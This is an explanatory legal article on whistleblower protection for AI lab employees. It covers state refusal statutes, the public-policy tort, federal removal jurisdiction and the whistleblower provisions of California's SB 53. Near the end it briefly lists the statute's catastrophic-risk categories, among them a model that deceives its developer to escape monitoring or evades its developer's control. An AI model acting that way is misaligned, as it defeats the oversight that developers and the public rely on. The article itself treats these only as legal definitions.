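# Whistleblower protection for AI lab employees: state statutes and federal jurisdiction

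## What can a dismissed AI lab employee sue for, and why does the court matter?

Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger, or who refuse to take part in it. The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and the states have their own statutes and court decisions, which vary considerably. An engineer at an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) depends mostly on state law. If the lab dismisses her for refusing an unlawful order, her claim will usually stay in state court, even if the order violated federal law.

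### At-will employment and its exceptions

Employment in the US is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and the worker may leave just as freely. Every state except Montana follows this default; Montana requires good cause once a probationary period is over. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has written the rule into its Labor Code.

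Unfairness alone does not make a dismissal unlawful, so the worker has to find an exception to at-will employment. Sometimes her contract promises dismissal only for cause, but offer letters in the technology industry usually say that employment is at will. More often she looks for a statute that forbids dismissal on grounds such as race, sex or union activity, or for certain kinds of reporting. She also needs a private right of action, which lets a person sue for breach of a statute instead of leaving enforcement to the government alone, and criminal statutes seldom give one.

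Judges have created another exception, the public-policy tort, which lets employees sue under state law over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy. The standard example is firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. The details vary by state, and some states barely recognise the claim.

Her remedies depend on which exception to at-will employment she uses. A contract claim generally yields lost pay. A tort claim can add damages for distress and, if the employer behaved badly enough, punitive damages. A statutory claim yields whatever remedies the legislature listed, which may include getting her job back. In a retaliation case she must also show why the employer acted, although some statutes shift part of that burden to the employer once she has shown a link between her conduct and the dismissal. An at-will employer can defend itself with any lawful reason, even a petty one,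 if it was the real reason for the dismissal.

### Refusing, reporting and speaking in public

Suppose a manager at a San Francisco AI lab tells an engineer to sign a statement to a federal agency that a model passed a safety test, when it did not. She refuses, and the lab dismisses her. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

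The engineer has refused an order but reported nothing. If she sues, she brings a refusal claim, a claim that the employer dismissed or punished her for declining to take part in unlawful activity. If she had reported the false statement to the lab's compliance office or to the agency, she would have a disclosure claim, a claim that the employer punished her for reporting a violation or danger, inside or outside the company. Many disputes involve both, since people who refuse an order tend to explain why. The two need separate treatment because a statute that protects reports may not cover a silent refusal. Such a statute may also cover only reports to an agency and not complaints to a manager.

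She might instead have posted the test results online or given them to a journalist, which is the riskiest course. The First Amendment does not by itself protect her, because it restrains the government and not private employers. Whistleblower statutes commonly protect only reports to listed recipients. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that even the main federal proposal for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They explain that without this limit, the law could let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets to a competitor.

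Legal protection depends on what an employee reports as well as whom she tells. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state laws protect reports of legal violations but not reports of danger, and they name New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical lab whose internal evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user gets round its safeguards. The lab adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubt that this is clearly illegal, so they also doubt that an employee could sue if the lab dismissed her for taking the results to a government agency. The engineer in the false-statement example is in a stronger position because the act she refused to commit is plainly a crime.

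### Why AI labs raise the issue

Whistleblower protection became an issue at AI labs in May 2024 through a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance and safety teams, had resigned in April and declined to sign the agreement, which barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo estimated that his was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

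The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May, and OpenAI backed down within a week. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. AIWI notes that Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provision.

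Nobody had dismissed Kokotajlo, so a law against retaliatory dismissal would have done little for him. Press coverage led OpenAI to withdraw the terms. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, and that another lab could propose similar terms. A court might decline to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee may not want to risk most of her savings on that outcome.

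On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they concern illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories asked the labs to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other processes have failed. These requests cover reporting and speaking, but not refusing to carry out an order. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, that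 the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to AIWI, it is not public whether the Commission acted on the complaint.

The reason for a dismissal can be hard to establish, as the first widely reported case of 2026 shows. In early January OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed the company's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had also raised child-safety concerns, and that OpenAI denied any connection between her departure and the issues she had raised. The public record does not settle which account is right. Even if she proved that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing the plan,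 that would not be enough in most states, because opposing a lawful product is not a protected act, although complaining that the product would break a child-protection law might be.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had been posting about AI safety on social media, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports the BBC's understanding that they were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. AI labs will often be able to argue that they dismissed an employee for mishandling information, because almost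 any evidence of danger at a lab is also confidential. An employee with a sincere safety concern can still lose if the lab dismissed her for how she handled documents, unless the law protects that handling as part of a report.

Other employees left voluntarily. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But he told the news outlet Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what competition would lead to later. Anthropic replied that it tests its models "aggressively" and publishes what it finds, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety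 reports, resigned soon afterwards and wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Neither man described an order to break the law. An employee who resigns also cannot sue for dismissal unless she can show that the employer made her position so intolerable that the law treats the resignation as a dismissal.

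The dispute at Google DeepMind in Britain was also about contracts. Several researchers resigned during 2026 over Google's military work, including Alex Turner in June and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and colleagues then found the same clause in their own contracts. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifelong part for new hires but has not changed existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids any term of a worker's contract to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, but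 some staff were still worried. One told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate. No US federal statute voids such terms in private employment generally, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do so for the rights it creates.

### Two court systems

Each US state has its own courts, from trial courts up to a highest court, usually called the state supreme court, which makes the final decision on what that state's law means. State courts can hear almost any kind of dispute, including most claims under federal law. In the separate federal system, district courts hold trials, courts of appeals review them, and the US Supreme Court is the highest court. Federal courts can hear only the kinds of cases that the Constitution and Congress have authorized them to hear.

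Two kinds of federal jurisdiction matter most in an employment dispute. Federal-question jurisdiction, under 28 U.S.C. 1331, covers cases that arise under federal law. Diversity jurisdiction covers state-law cases between citizens of different states where more than $75,000 is at stake. A company counts as a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, so an engineer who lives in California and sues a lab headquartered in San Francisco cannot use diversity jurisdiction.

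The plaintiff chooses the court first, by filing her complaint there. The defendant may then try to change it. Removal is a defendant's transfer of a case from state to federal court, and remand is the federal court's order sending it back. If the engineer sues under California law, the steps are these:

1. She files her complaint in the state trial court in San Francisco and serves it on the lab.
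2. The lab has 30 days from service to file a notice of removal in the local federal district court. It needs nobody's permission, and the state court must stop work on the case. But the lab may remove only a case that she could have filed in federal court to begin with.
3. She can ask the federal judge to remand. The lab then has to show that the federal court has jurisdiction. If she objects only to a fault in the procedure, such as a late notice, she must do so within 30 days. An objection that the court lacks jurisdiction has no such deadline, and the judge must remand for that reason even if neither side raises it.
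4. If the judge remands, the case resumes in state court, and the lab usually cannot appeal. If the judge keeps it, the federal court decides her California claim under California law.

The same law therefore governs the dismissal in state and federal court, but the judge, jury and procedure differ. Employees tend to prefer state court, and employers tend to move cases to federal court when they can. The two sides cannot create federal jurisdiction by agreement, and an appeals court that finds it was missing must set aside the judgment, even after a full trial. Many employees never reach either court because their contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator.

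The engineer in the false-statement example must first establish whether any law protects an employee who refused an order but reported nothing, and if so, which one. Section 1001 makes the false statement a crime but gives her no private right of action, so she must look for a claim elsewhere, most obviously in California's statutes and its public-policy tort. California law would create the claim, but to win it she would have to show that signing would have been a federal crime. A federal court can hear such a case only if it passes the Supreme Court's *Grable* test, which few state-law claims do.

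## When does state law protect someone dismissed for refusing to break the law?

The public-policy tort began with the dismissal of a business agent for a Teamsters union local. In 1955 a committee of the California legislature called him to testify. By his account, the local's secretary-treasurer told him to give false answers. He told the truth, and the union dismissed him the next day. The trial judge ruled for the union without a trial, and the agent appealed.

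No statute forbade the dismissal in *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), so the California Court of Appeal took the public policy from the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to commit or solicit perjury. The court accepted that the threat of prosecution would often be deterrent enough. But it held that the civil law must also deny the employer its usual freedom to dismiss, because otherwise an employer could make someone's job depend on committing a felony.

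*Petermann* left open what kind of claim the worker had, a question the California Supreme Court settled for California in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years and dealt with its independent service stations around Bakersfield. He alleged that Arco pressed him to "threaten [and] cajole" the dealers into holding petrol prices at or below a level it set, and dismissed him in 1975 because he refused. Arco's personnel records gave the reason as incompetence and unsatisfactory performance.

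Arco conceded that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime, but argued that the worker could sue only for breach of contract, which would have ruled out punitive damages. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the law imposes the duty not to punish such a refusal on every employer, independently of anything the employer promised, and that breaching such a duty is a tort. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that the legislature had already written the at-will rule and its exceptions and that judges should not add another. Courts in other states still give that reason when they keep the tort narrow.

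From 1888 until 1985, Texas applied the at-will rule without any judge-made exception. In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court created what it called "a very narrow exception" for an employee dismissed solely for refusing to perform an illegal act. Michael Hauck, a deckhand, testified that his employer told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water every day. He saw a placard on board warning that this was illegal, and a US Coast Guard officer told him the same by telephone. He then refused, and he said the company fired him for it. The company said it fired him for refusing to swab the deck and man a radio watch.

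Federal law figured in two of these three cases. Tameny relied on the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and on a consent decree from a federal prosecution of Arco, alongside California's own antitrust law. Hauck relied on what a federal officer had told him, and the Texas court expressly based its exception on the criminal laws of both Texas and the United States. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), which involved an inspector who had complained of defective aircraft parts, the California Supreme Court accepted federal air-safety regulations as a source of public policy. A state tort can therefore protect someone who refuses to break a federal law. Judges considered the separate question of whether a federal court can hear such a case in removal disputes such as *Willy v. Coastal*.

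### The elements of the tort

Nearly every state that recognises the tort requires a clear public policy, but states differ most over which sources can establish one. California requires a fundamental policy found in a constitutional or statutory provision, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Cabesuela v. Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc* (1998). Other states also accept regulations, earlier court decisions or codes of professional ethics.

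Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, a student note in The Georgetown Law Journal, sorts the states into two groups. In most of them the worker must point to a well-defined policy and fit her case into one of four categories: refusing to commit an unlawful act, performing a public duty such as jury service, exercising a statutory right, or whistleblowing. A few states, among them Washington, Ohio and West Virginia, have dropped the categories and use a test with four elements:

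1. **Clarity:** a clear public policy exists.
2. **Jeopardy:** discouraging what the employee did would endanger that policy.
3. **Causation:** her conduct caused the dismissal.
4. **Absence of justification:** the employer has no overriding reason for dismissing her.

A worker dismissed for refusing to commit a crime should do well under either approach, since the criminal statute supplies the policy and punishing refusals plainly undermines it. She is more likely to have trouble proving causation. In Texas she must prove that the employer dismissed her "for no reason other than" the refusal. If a jury believed that the company fired Hauck both for refusing to pump the bilges and for refusing to swab the deck, he would lose. Few workers have a spotless record, so many employers could defend themselves by pointing to another genuine complaint.

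Texas also limits who counts as having refused. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2008) noted that the state's supreme court had declined to extend the exception to an employee who was not asked to take part directly in the illegal act. An engineer in Austin dismissed for objecting to a colleague's false statement has no claim of this kind, though she would have one if her manager had dismissed her for refusing to sign it herself.

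Washington matters because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Its supreme court has read the clarity element generously. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), as Ali recounts, Loomis dismissed an armoured-truck driver who broke a strict company rule by leaving his vehicle to help a woman held at knifepoint. No statute covered the situation, but the court found a public policy of protecting human life by combining sources such as the law of self-defence and the rule that lets police enter a home without a warrant in an emergency. In *Danny v. Laidlaw Transit Services* (2008), where an employer dismissed a woman some months after she took time off to move her children to a shelter, the court found a clear policy against domestic violence. Neither plaintiff had refused an order to break the law, but the decisions suggest that a Washington court might find a clear policy in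 a lab employee's case even where no statute forbids the particular act.

### Refusal clauses in state statutes

Several legislatures have written the refusal claim into a statute, and small differences in wording decide many cases.

California Labor Code section 1102.5(c) protects a worker who refuses to take part in something that "would result in a violation" of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The clause covers any form of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and denial of promotion. The legislature last amended the section in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. FindLaw reproduces the full text.

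New York Labor Law section 740(2)(c), as published by the New York State Senate, protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice". "Such" refers to paragraph (a), which covers anything the employee reasonably believes is unlawful or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She can therefore refuse to take part in something lawful if she reasonably believes it is that dangerous. She has two years to sue and a right to a jury trial, according to the copy of the statute posted by Ithaca College.

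New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA) also protects an employee who refuses to take part in activity she reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. She has only one year to sue.

Minnesota Statutes section 181.932 protects an employee who refuses an order that she "has an objective basis in fact to believe" violates a law or regulation, but only if she tells the employer that this is why she is refusing. The clause does not protect someone who quietly leaves the task undone or blames a heavy workload.

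Florida Statutes section 448.102(3) protects an employee who has "[o]bjected to, or refused to participate in" an employer's practice "which is in violation of a law, rule, or regulation". Florida has never recognised the public-policy tort, so an employee the statute does not cover usually has no other legal remedy.

| Law | Who is covered | Must the order really be unlawful? | Does danger alone count? | Causation | Main remedies |
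| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California 1102.5(c) | Public and private employees | Yes | No | Contributing factor, after which the burden shifts to the employer | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
| California tort | Employees | The leading refusal cases involved plain crimes | Only if a statute or constitution supplies the policy | Substantial motivating reason | Lost pay, distress, punitive damages |
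| New York 740(2)(c) | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | No, reasonable belief is enough | Yes, if substantial, specific and to the public | "Because" of the refusal | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees; punitive damages if wilful |
| New Jersey CEPA | People working under the employer's control and direction | No, reasonable belief is enough | Yes, if the practice conflicts with a clear public policy | Refusal made a difference to the decision | Reinstatement, back pay, distress, punitive damages, legal fees |
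| Minnesota 181.932 | Employees, not contractors | No, but the belief needs an objective basis in fact | No | "Because" of the refusal | Damages, injunction, legal fees |
| Florida 448.102(3) | Staff of private employers with ten or more workers | Yes | No | "Because" of the refusal | Reinstatement, back pay, damages; the court may award legal fees to whichever side wins |
| Washington tort | Employees | Policy must be clear | Possibly, after *Gardner* | Conduct caused the dismissal, with no overriding justification | Lost pay and distress, but no punitive damages |
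| Texas tort | Employees told to take part themselves | Yes, and the law must carry criminal penalties | No | Sole reason | Tort damages, with punitive damages for malice |

Florida's rule on legal fees can deter employees from suing, because an engineer who sues and loses may have to pay her former employer's legal fees. California's section 1102.5 lets the court award fees to a successful plaintiff but has no such provision for employers.

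### Must the order really have been unlawful?

An employee has to decide whether to obey an order before any court has ruled on whether it is legal. She may have no lawyer and know only some of the facts. If the law protects her only when the order was actually illegal, she bears the risk of being mistaken, but the employer bears that risk if she only needs a reasonable belief that the order was illegal.

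California's statute puts the risk of being wrong about the law on the employee who refuses an order. The leading decision is the California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). Patrick Nejadian was a senior environmental health official who dealt with private septic systems. He said that after a wildfire destroyed homes in the county, the head of his division told him to disregard some requirements of "the Code" and approve rebuilding plans that relied on the old systems. He refused. His next performance rating fell, and the county later turned down his requests for a transfer and a promotion. A jury awarded him almost $300,000, which the trial judge reduced by about $40,000.

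The appeal court overturned Nejadian's entire award. It held that a plaintiff under section 1102.5(c) must identify both the specific activity she refused and the specific law that the activity would have violated. The judge first decides, as a question of law, whether the activity would have violated that law. If so, a jury decides whether the employer retaliated because of the refusal. Nejadian had mostly spoken of "the Code" in general terms. The plumbing code he seemed to have in mind allowed exceptions for buildings lost to fire, and he had not shown that the exceptions did not apply. His lawyer also relied on the county's guidelines for rebuilding after fires, but the court held that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so refusing to depart from them is not protected.

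AI labs publish safety policies and make voluntary commitments about testing. An engineer who refuses to breach one of these has no claim under California Labor Code section 1102.5(c) on that ground alone, unless a law, such as the state's 2025 AI safety statute SB 53, obliges the lab to comply.

An employee who reports a suspected violation has more room for error, because section 1102.5(b) requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation. In a recent case, Manuel Contreras, a sanitation worker, thought his employer was breaking California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. He had misread the Act, since he did not claim that the difference was related to sex, race or ethnicity. However, a deputy labor commissioner had mistakenly told him there was a potential violation. A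 jury found for him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because Contreras was wrong about the law. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and said that an employee may be mistaken about the law, the facts or both, CDF Labor Law (2025) reports. The employee's belief must still be objectively reasonable. In the passage that Plaintiff Magazine (2026) reprints, the court accepted that a lay employee's misreading of the law may sometimes be unreasonable, and generally left that question to the jury.

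So an employee in California is safer if she explains her refusal. Telling a manager "I won't do this because it is illegal" is a disclosure to a person with authority over her, and it can support a claim under subdivision (b) even if the claim under (c) fails. The California Supreme Court held in *Kolla's* (2023) that a report counts as a disclosure even if the employer already knows what it says.

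Florida's appeal courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether an employee must show an actual violation of the law. In *Aery* (2013), the Fourth District borrowed a standard from federal discrimination law and held that a good-faith, objectively reasonable belief in a violation was enough. In *Kearns* (2015), the Second District found no such standard in the statute's text and required an actual violation. The First and Fifth Districts later sided with the Second.

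The Florida Supreme Court ended the conflict on 28 May 2026 in *Gessner v. Southern Company* (reproduced by FindLaw). Clint Gessner, a welder mechanic at a power plant in Pensacola, had objected to practices he thought unsafe, including repairs to hydrogen lines while the turbines were running. The company said it dismissed him for using racially disparaging language at a meeting, after several formal reprimands. Gessner argued that he needed only a reasonable belief that the practices were illegal. The court disagreed and ruled against him because he had offered evidence of his concerns but had not shown that any of the practices broke a law.

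The majority also rejected the strictest reading of "actual violation". An act qualifies if it is by definition against the law, even if the employer never carried it out and no authority has found it illegal. The court gave the example of a worker whose supervisor fires him on the spot for refusing to dump hazardous waste in a waterway. Dumping it would be a crime, so the statute protects him even if nobody ever does it. But if the supposed waste turns out to be only water, the statute does not protect him, whatever he believed it was.

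Refusal claims need the first half of that ruling, on future conduct, because a successful refusal often prevents the illegal act. That half may be less secure than the second. Chief Justice Muñiz agreed that Gessner should lose but would not join the discussion of future conduct. He pointed out that Gessner's case concerned only things the company had already done, and that an act that has not happened may not be an "activity, policy, or practice of the employer."

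Courts in both states relied mainly on the text. California's legislature included "reasonable cause to believe" in the clauses on disclosure but not in the clause on refusal. Florida's used words like "suspected" in its whistleblower law for public employees but not in this one. These readings are hard to fault. The result also has some merit, because a refusal stops the employer's work in a way that a report does not, and a manager should not have to give up a lawful project because an employee has misread a regulation.

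The argument against a strict rule is that it puts the employee at risk whether she refuses or obeys. She can lose her job without a remedy if she refuses an order that turns out to be lawful, and she may face prosecution if she obeys one that turns out to be criminal. The risk is greatest where the law is new or unclear, as much of the law on AI is.

New York's legislature changed this with a few words. The earlier version of its statute, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected refusals only where the practice was "in violation of a law, rule or regulation". Its disclosure clause also required the violation to endanger the public. Since January 2022, a reasonable belief that the practice is either illegal or dangerous has been enough.

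### Proving why the employer acted

In almost every case described so far, the employer gave another reason for the dismissal. Arco recorded the reason as incompetence, Sabine Pilot said the deck had not been swabbed, and Gulf Power cited Gessner's language. The burden of proof decides many of these disputes, because the employer knows why it acted and holds most of the documents.

California's statute is unusually favourable to employees here, although courts were slow to apply it. The California Supreme Court case *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) concerned Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman who looked after PPG's products in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson refused and sent two anonymous complaints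 to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it dismissed Lawson for poor performance, and he had been missing his sales targets.

Lawson sued in federal court, where the judge applied a three-step test that the US Supreme Court devised for discrimination cases in *McDonnell Douglas* (1973). The employee first makes a basic case of retaliation. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the employee must show that the reason is a pretext. Lawson could not show pretext, so he lost without a trial. He appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which asked California's highest court whether this was the right test.

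It was not. Since 2003, section 1102.6 of the Labor Code has set out a different one, which the legislature adopted after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom:

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her protected conduct was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the only factor or the main one.
2. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

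The practical difference is greatest for an employee with a mixed record. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, Lawson's missed targets nearly defeated his claim because they were real. Under section 1102.6, he can win despite having missed them, unless PPG proves that it would have dismissed him for that even if he had never complained. In Texas, the missed targets would defeat his claim if they played any part in his dismissal.

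Section 1102.6 applies only to claims under section 1102.5. In a tort claim, a California jury decides whether the refusal was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal, a harder standard for the employee to meet than showing it was a contributing factor.

### Gaps in the statutes, and what the tort can fill

Ali describes three common weaknesses in state whistleblower statutes. Many cover only public employees, which excludes everyone at a private AI lab. Many protect a report only if it goes first to the right recipient, which is a supervisor in some states and the government in others. Most require that the conduct was illegal, or at least that the employee reasonably believed it was.

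The public-policy tort can help with each of these. Two dental workers in Ohio, Barbara Blackburn and Heather Esposito, told their employer that a dentist was coming to work hungover and had injured a patient. The employer dismissed Esposito and allegedly dismissed Blackburn too. Their claim under Ohio's whistleblower statute failed because the statute required a criminal offence and the court saw none, but their public-policy claim could go to trial. Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia, told her supervisor that understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible, and the hospital dismissed her. The state's whistleblower statute did not protect her because understaffing broke no Georgia law, and she could not bring a public-policy claim because Georgia does not recognise the tort.

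But courts often find public policy only where a statute already forbids the conduct. Ali argues that the tort then adds little, because the employee could usually sue under the whistleblower statute instead. That seems right for employees who report violations, but less so for those who refuse to break the law, because the tort began with refusals and not every whistleblower statute covers them.

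Even a criminal statute does not always supply the public policy needed for a claim. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that colleagues were sabotaging the company's lines to earn overtime, and he alleged that someone had died because emergency calls could not get through. State law made the sabotage a crime, but in 2023 the state's highest court ruled against him because it read the statute as protecting property and thought it too vague to put employers on notice of a public policy. Ali lists West Virginia among the states that use the flexible four-element test, so using that test evidently does not guarantee that a state's courts will apply it generously.

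Ali proposes that courts build on *Gardner* and *Danny* and protect any employee who reports a reasonable concern about public health or safety to a supervisor, whether or not the conduct is illegal. The employee would still have to prove causation, and the employer could still offer an overriding justification. Ali argues that an internal report places little burden on the employer and may save lives. The proposal faces the objection Justice Clark raised in *Tameny*, that judges would be making policy that belongs to the legislature. It also covers only internal reports, and the argument for it does not extend easily to employees who refuse to work on a lawful but dangerous project, because a refusal burdens the employer much more than a report does.

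For now, employees who object to dangers that break no law depend mainly on a handful of statutes. New York's is the best known. Ali adds Maine's, which covers good-faith reports of any condition that would put someone's health or safety at risk, and Colorado's, which may reach only workplace dangers. New Jersey's CEPA also applies where a clear public policy is at stake. Courts have issued few decisions on New York's new wording, but an early one was lenient. In *Owens v. Delta Airlines* (2025), a federal judge let a flight attendant's claim proceed after she had complained that a new uniform gave her an allergic reaction, and accepted that a danger to one person could be enough.

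### The false-statement example under California law

The San Francisco engineer who refuses to sign a false safety statement to a federal agency has a strong claim under section 1102.5(c). She can name both the activity (signing the statement) and the law it would violate (18 U.S.C. 1001). The clause expressly covers federal statutes, and she need not have reported anything.

The lab's best reply would be that the statement was true, for example because the model failed on one run but passed on a second, or because the agency never defined a pass. If signing would not have been a crime, the claim under (c) fails, even if she sincerely believed it would have been. Under *Nejadian*, legality is a question for the judge, and the court there said that answering it required no findings of fact. That was plausible for a dispute over what a plumbing code allowed. Here, the answer depends on what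 happened in a test, whether the statement mattered to the agency, and what the engineer knew. The court did not explain who decides disputed facts like these, and a judge might well put them to the jury before ruling on the law.

She can add a claim under subdivision (b), but only if she told her manager why she would not sign. That claim can succeed even if she was honestly and reasonably mistaken about the test. She would also plead the public-policy tort, since her facts are close to *Petermann*, except that they involve a federal agency instead of a state legislature. The tort would let her seek damages for distress and punitive damages in addition to what the statute provides.

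The lab might argue that it dismissed her for another reason, such as a poor performance review or a missed deadline. Under section 1102.6, she would need to show only that her refusal contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A review written before the refusal would help the lab far more than one written the week after.

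She should be careful with documents. Under section 1102.5(g), the statute does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a lab will probably treat its evaluation results as trade secrets. Refusing is safer in this respect than sending a report with the test logs attached, because it does not require her to take or send anything. If she copies the logs to a personal account to prove her case later, she gives the lab a separate reason to dismiss her and an argument that the statute does not apply. She can instead ask for the logs through the court after she sues.

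## What do the state AI laws add, and which refusals at a lab would be covered?

The San Francisco engineer could refuse to sign the false statement because lying to the federal government was already a crime. Many other orders that might trouble a lab employee were legal until recently, and some still are. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws aimed at companies that train the most powerful AI models. All but New York's include whistleblower clauses.

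The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on what AI developers must publish and report are in the Business and Professions Code, and its protections for employees who report dangers are in the Labor Code, starting at section 1107. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

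### SB 53's whistleblower sections

Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if harm results, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition might cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

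An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

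A covered employee can report two kinds of thing, provided she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. One is a violation of SB 53's publication and reporting rules. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that stems from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anything illegal is involved. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

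- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. The law bans confidentiality agreements only where they would block a report to one of the listed recipients or a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the ban too broadly, as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

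Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused. She needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an honest employee with weak grounds could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished her.

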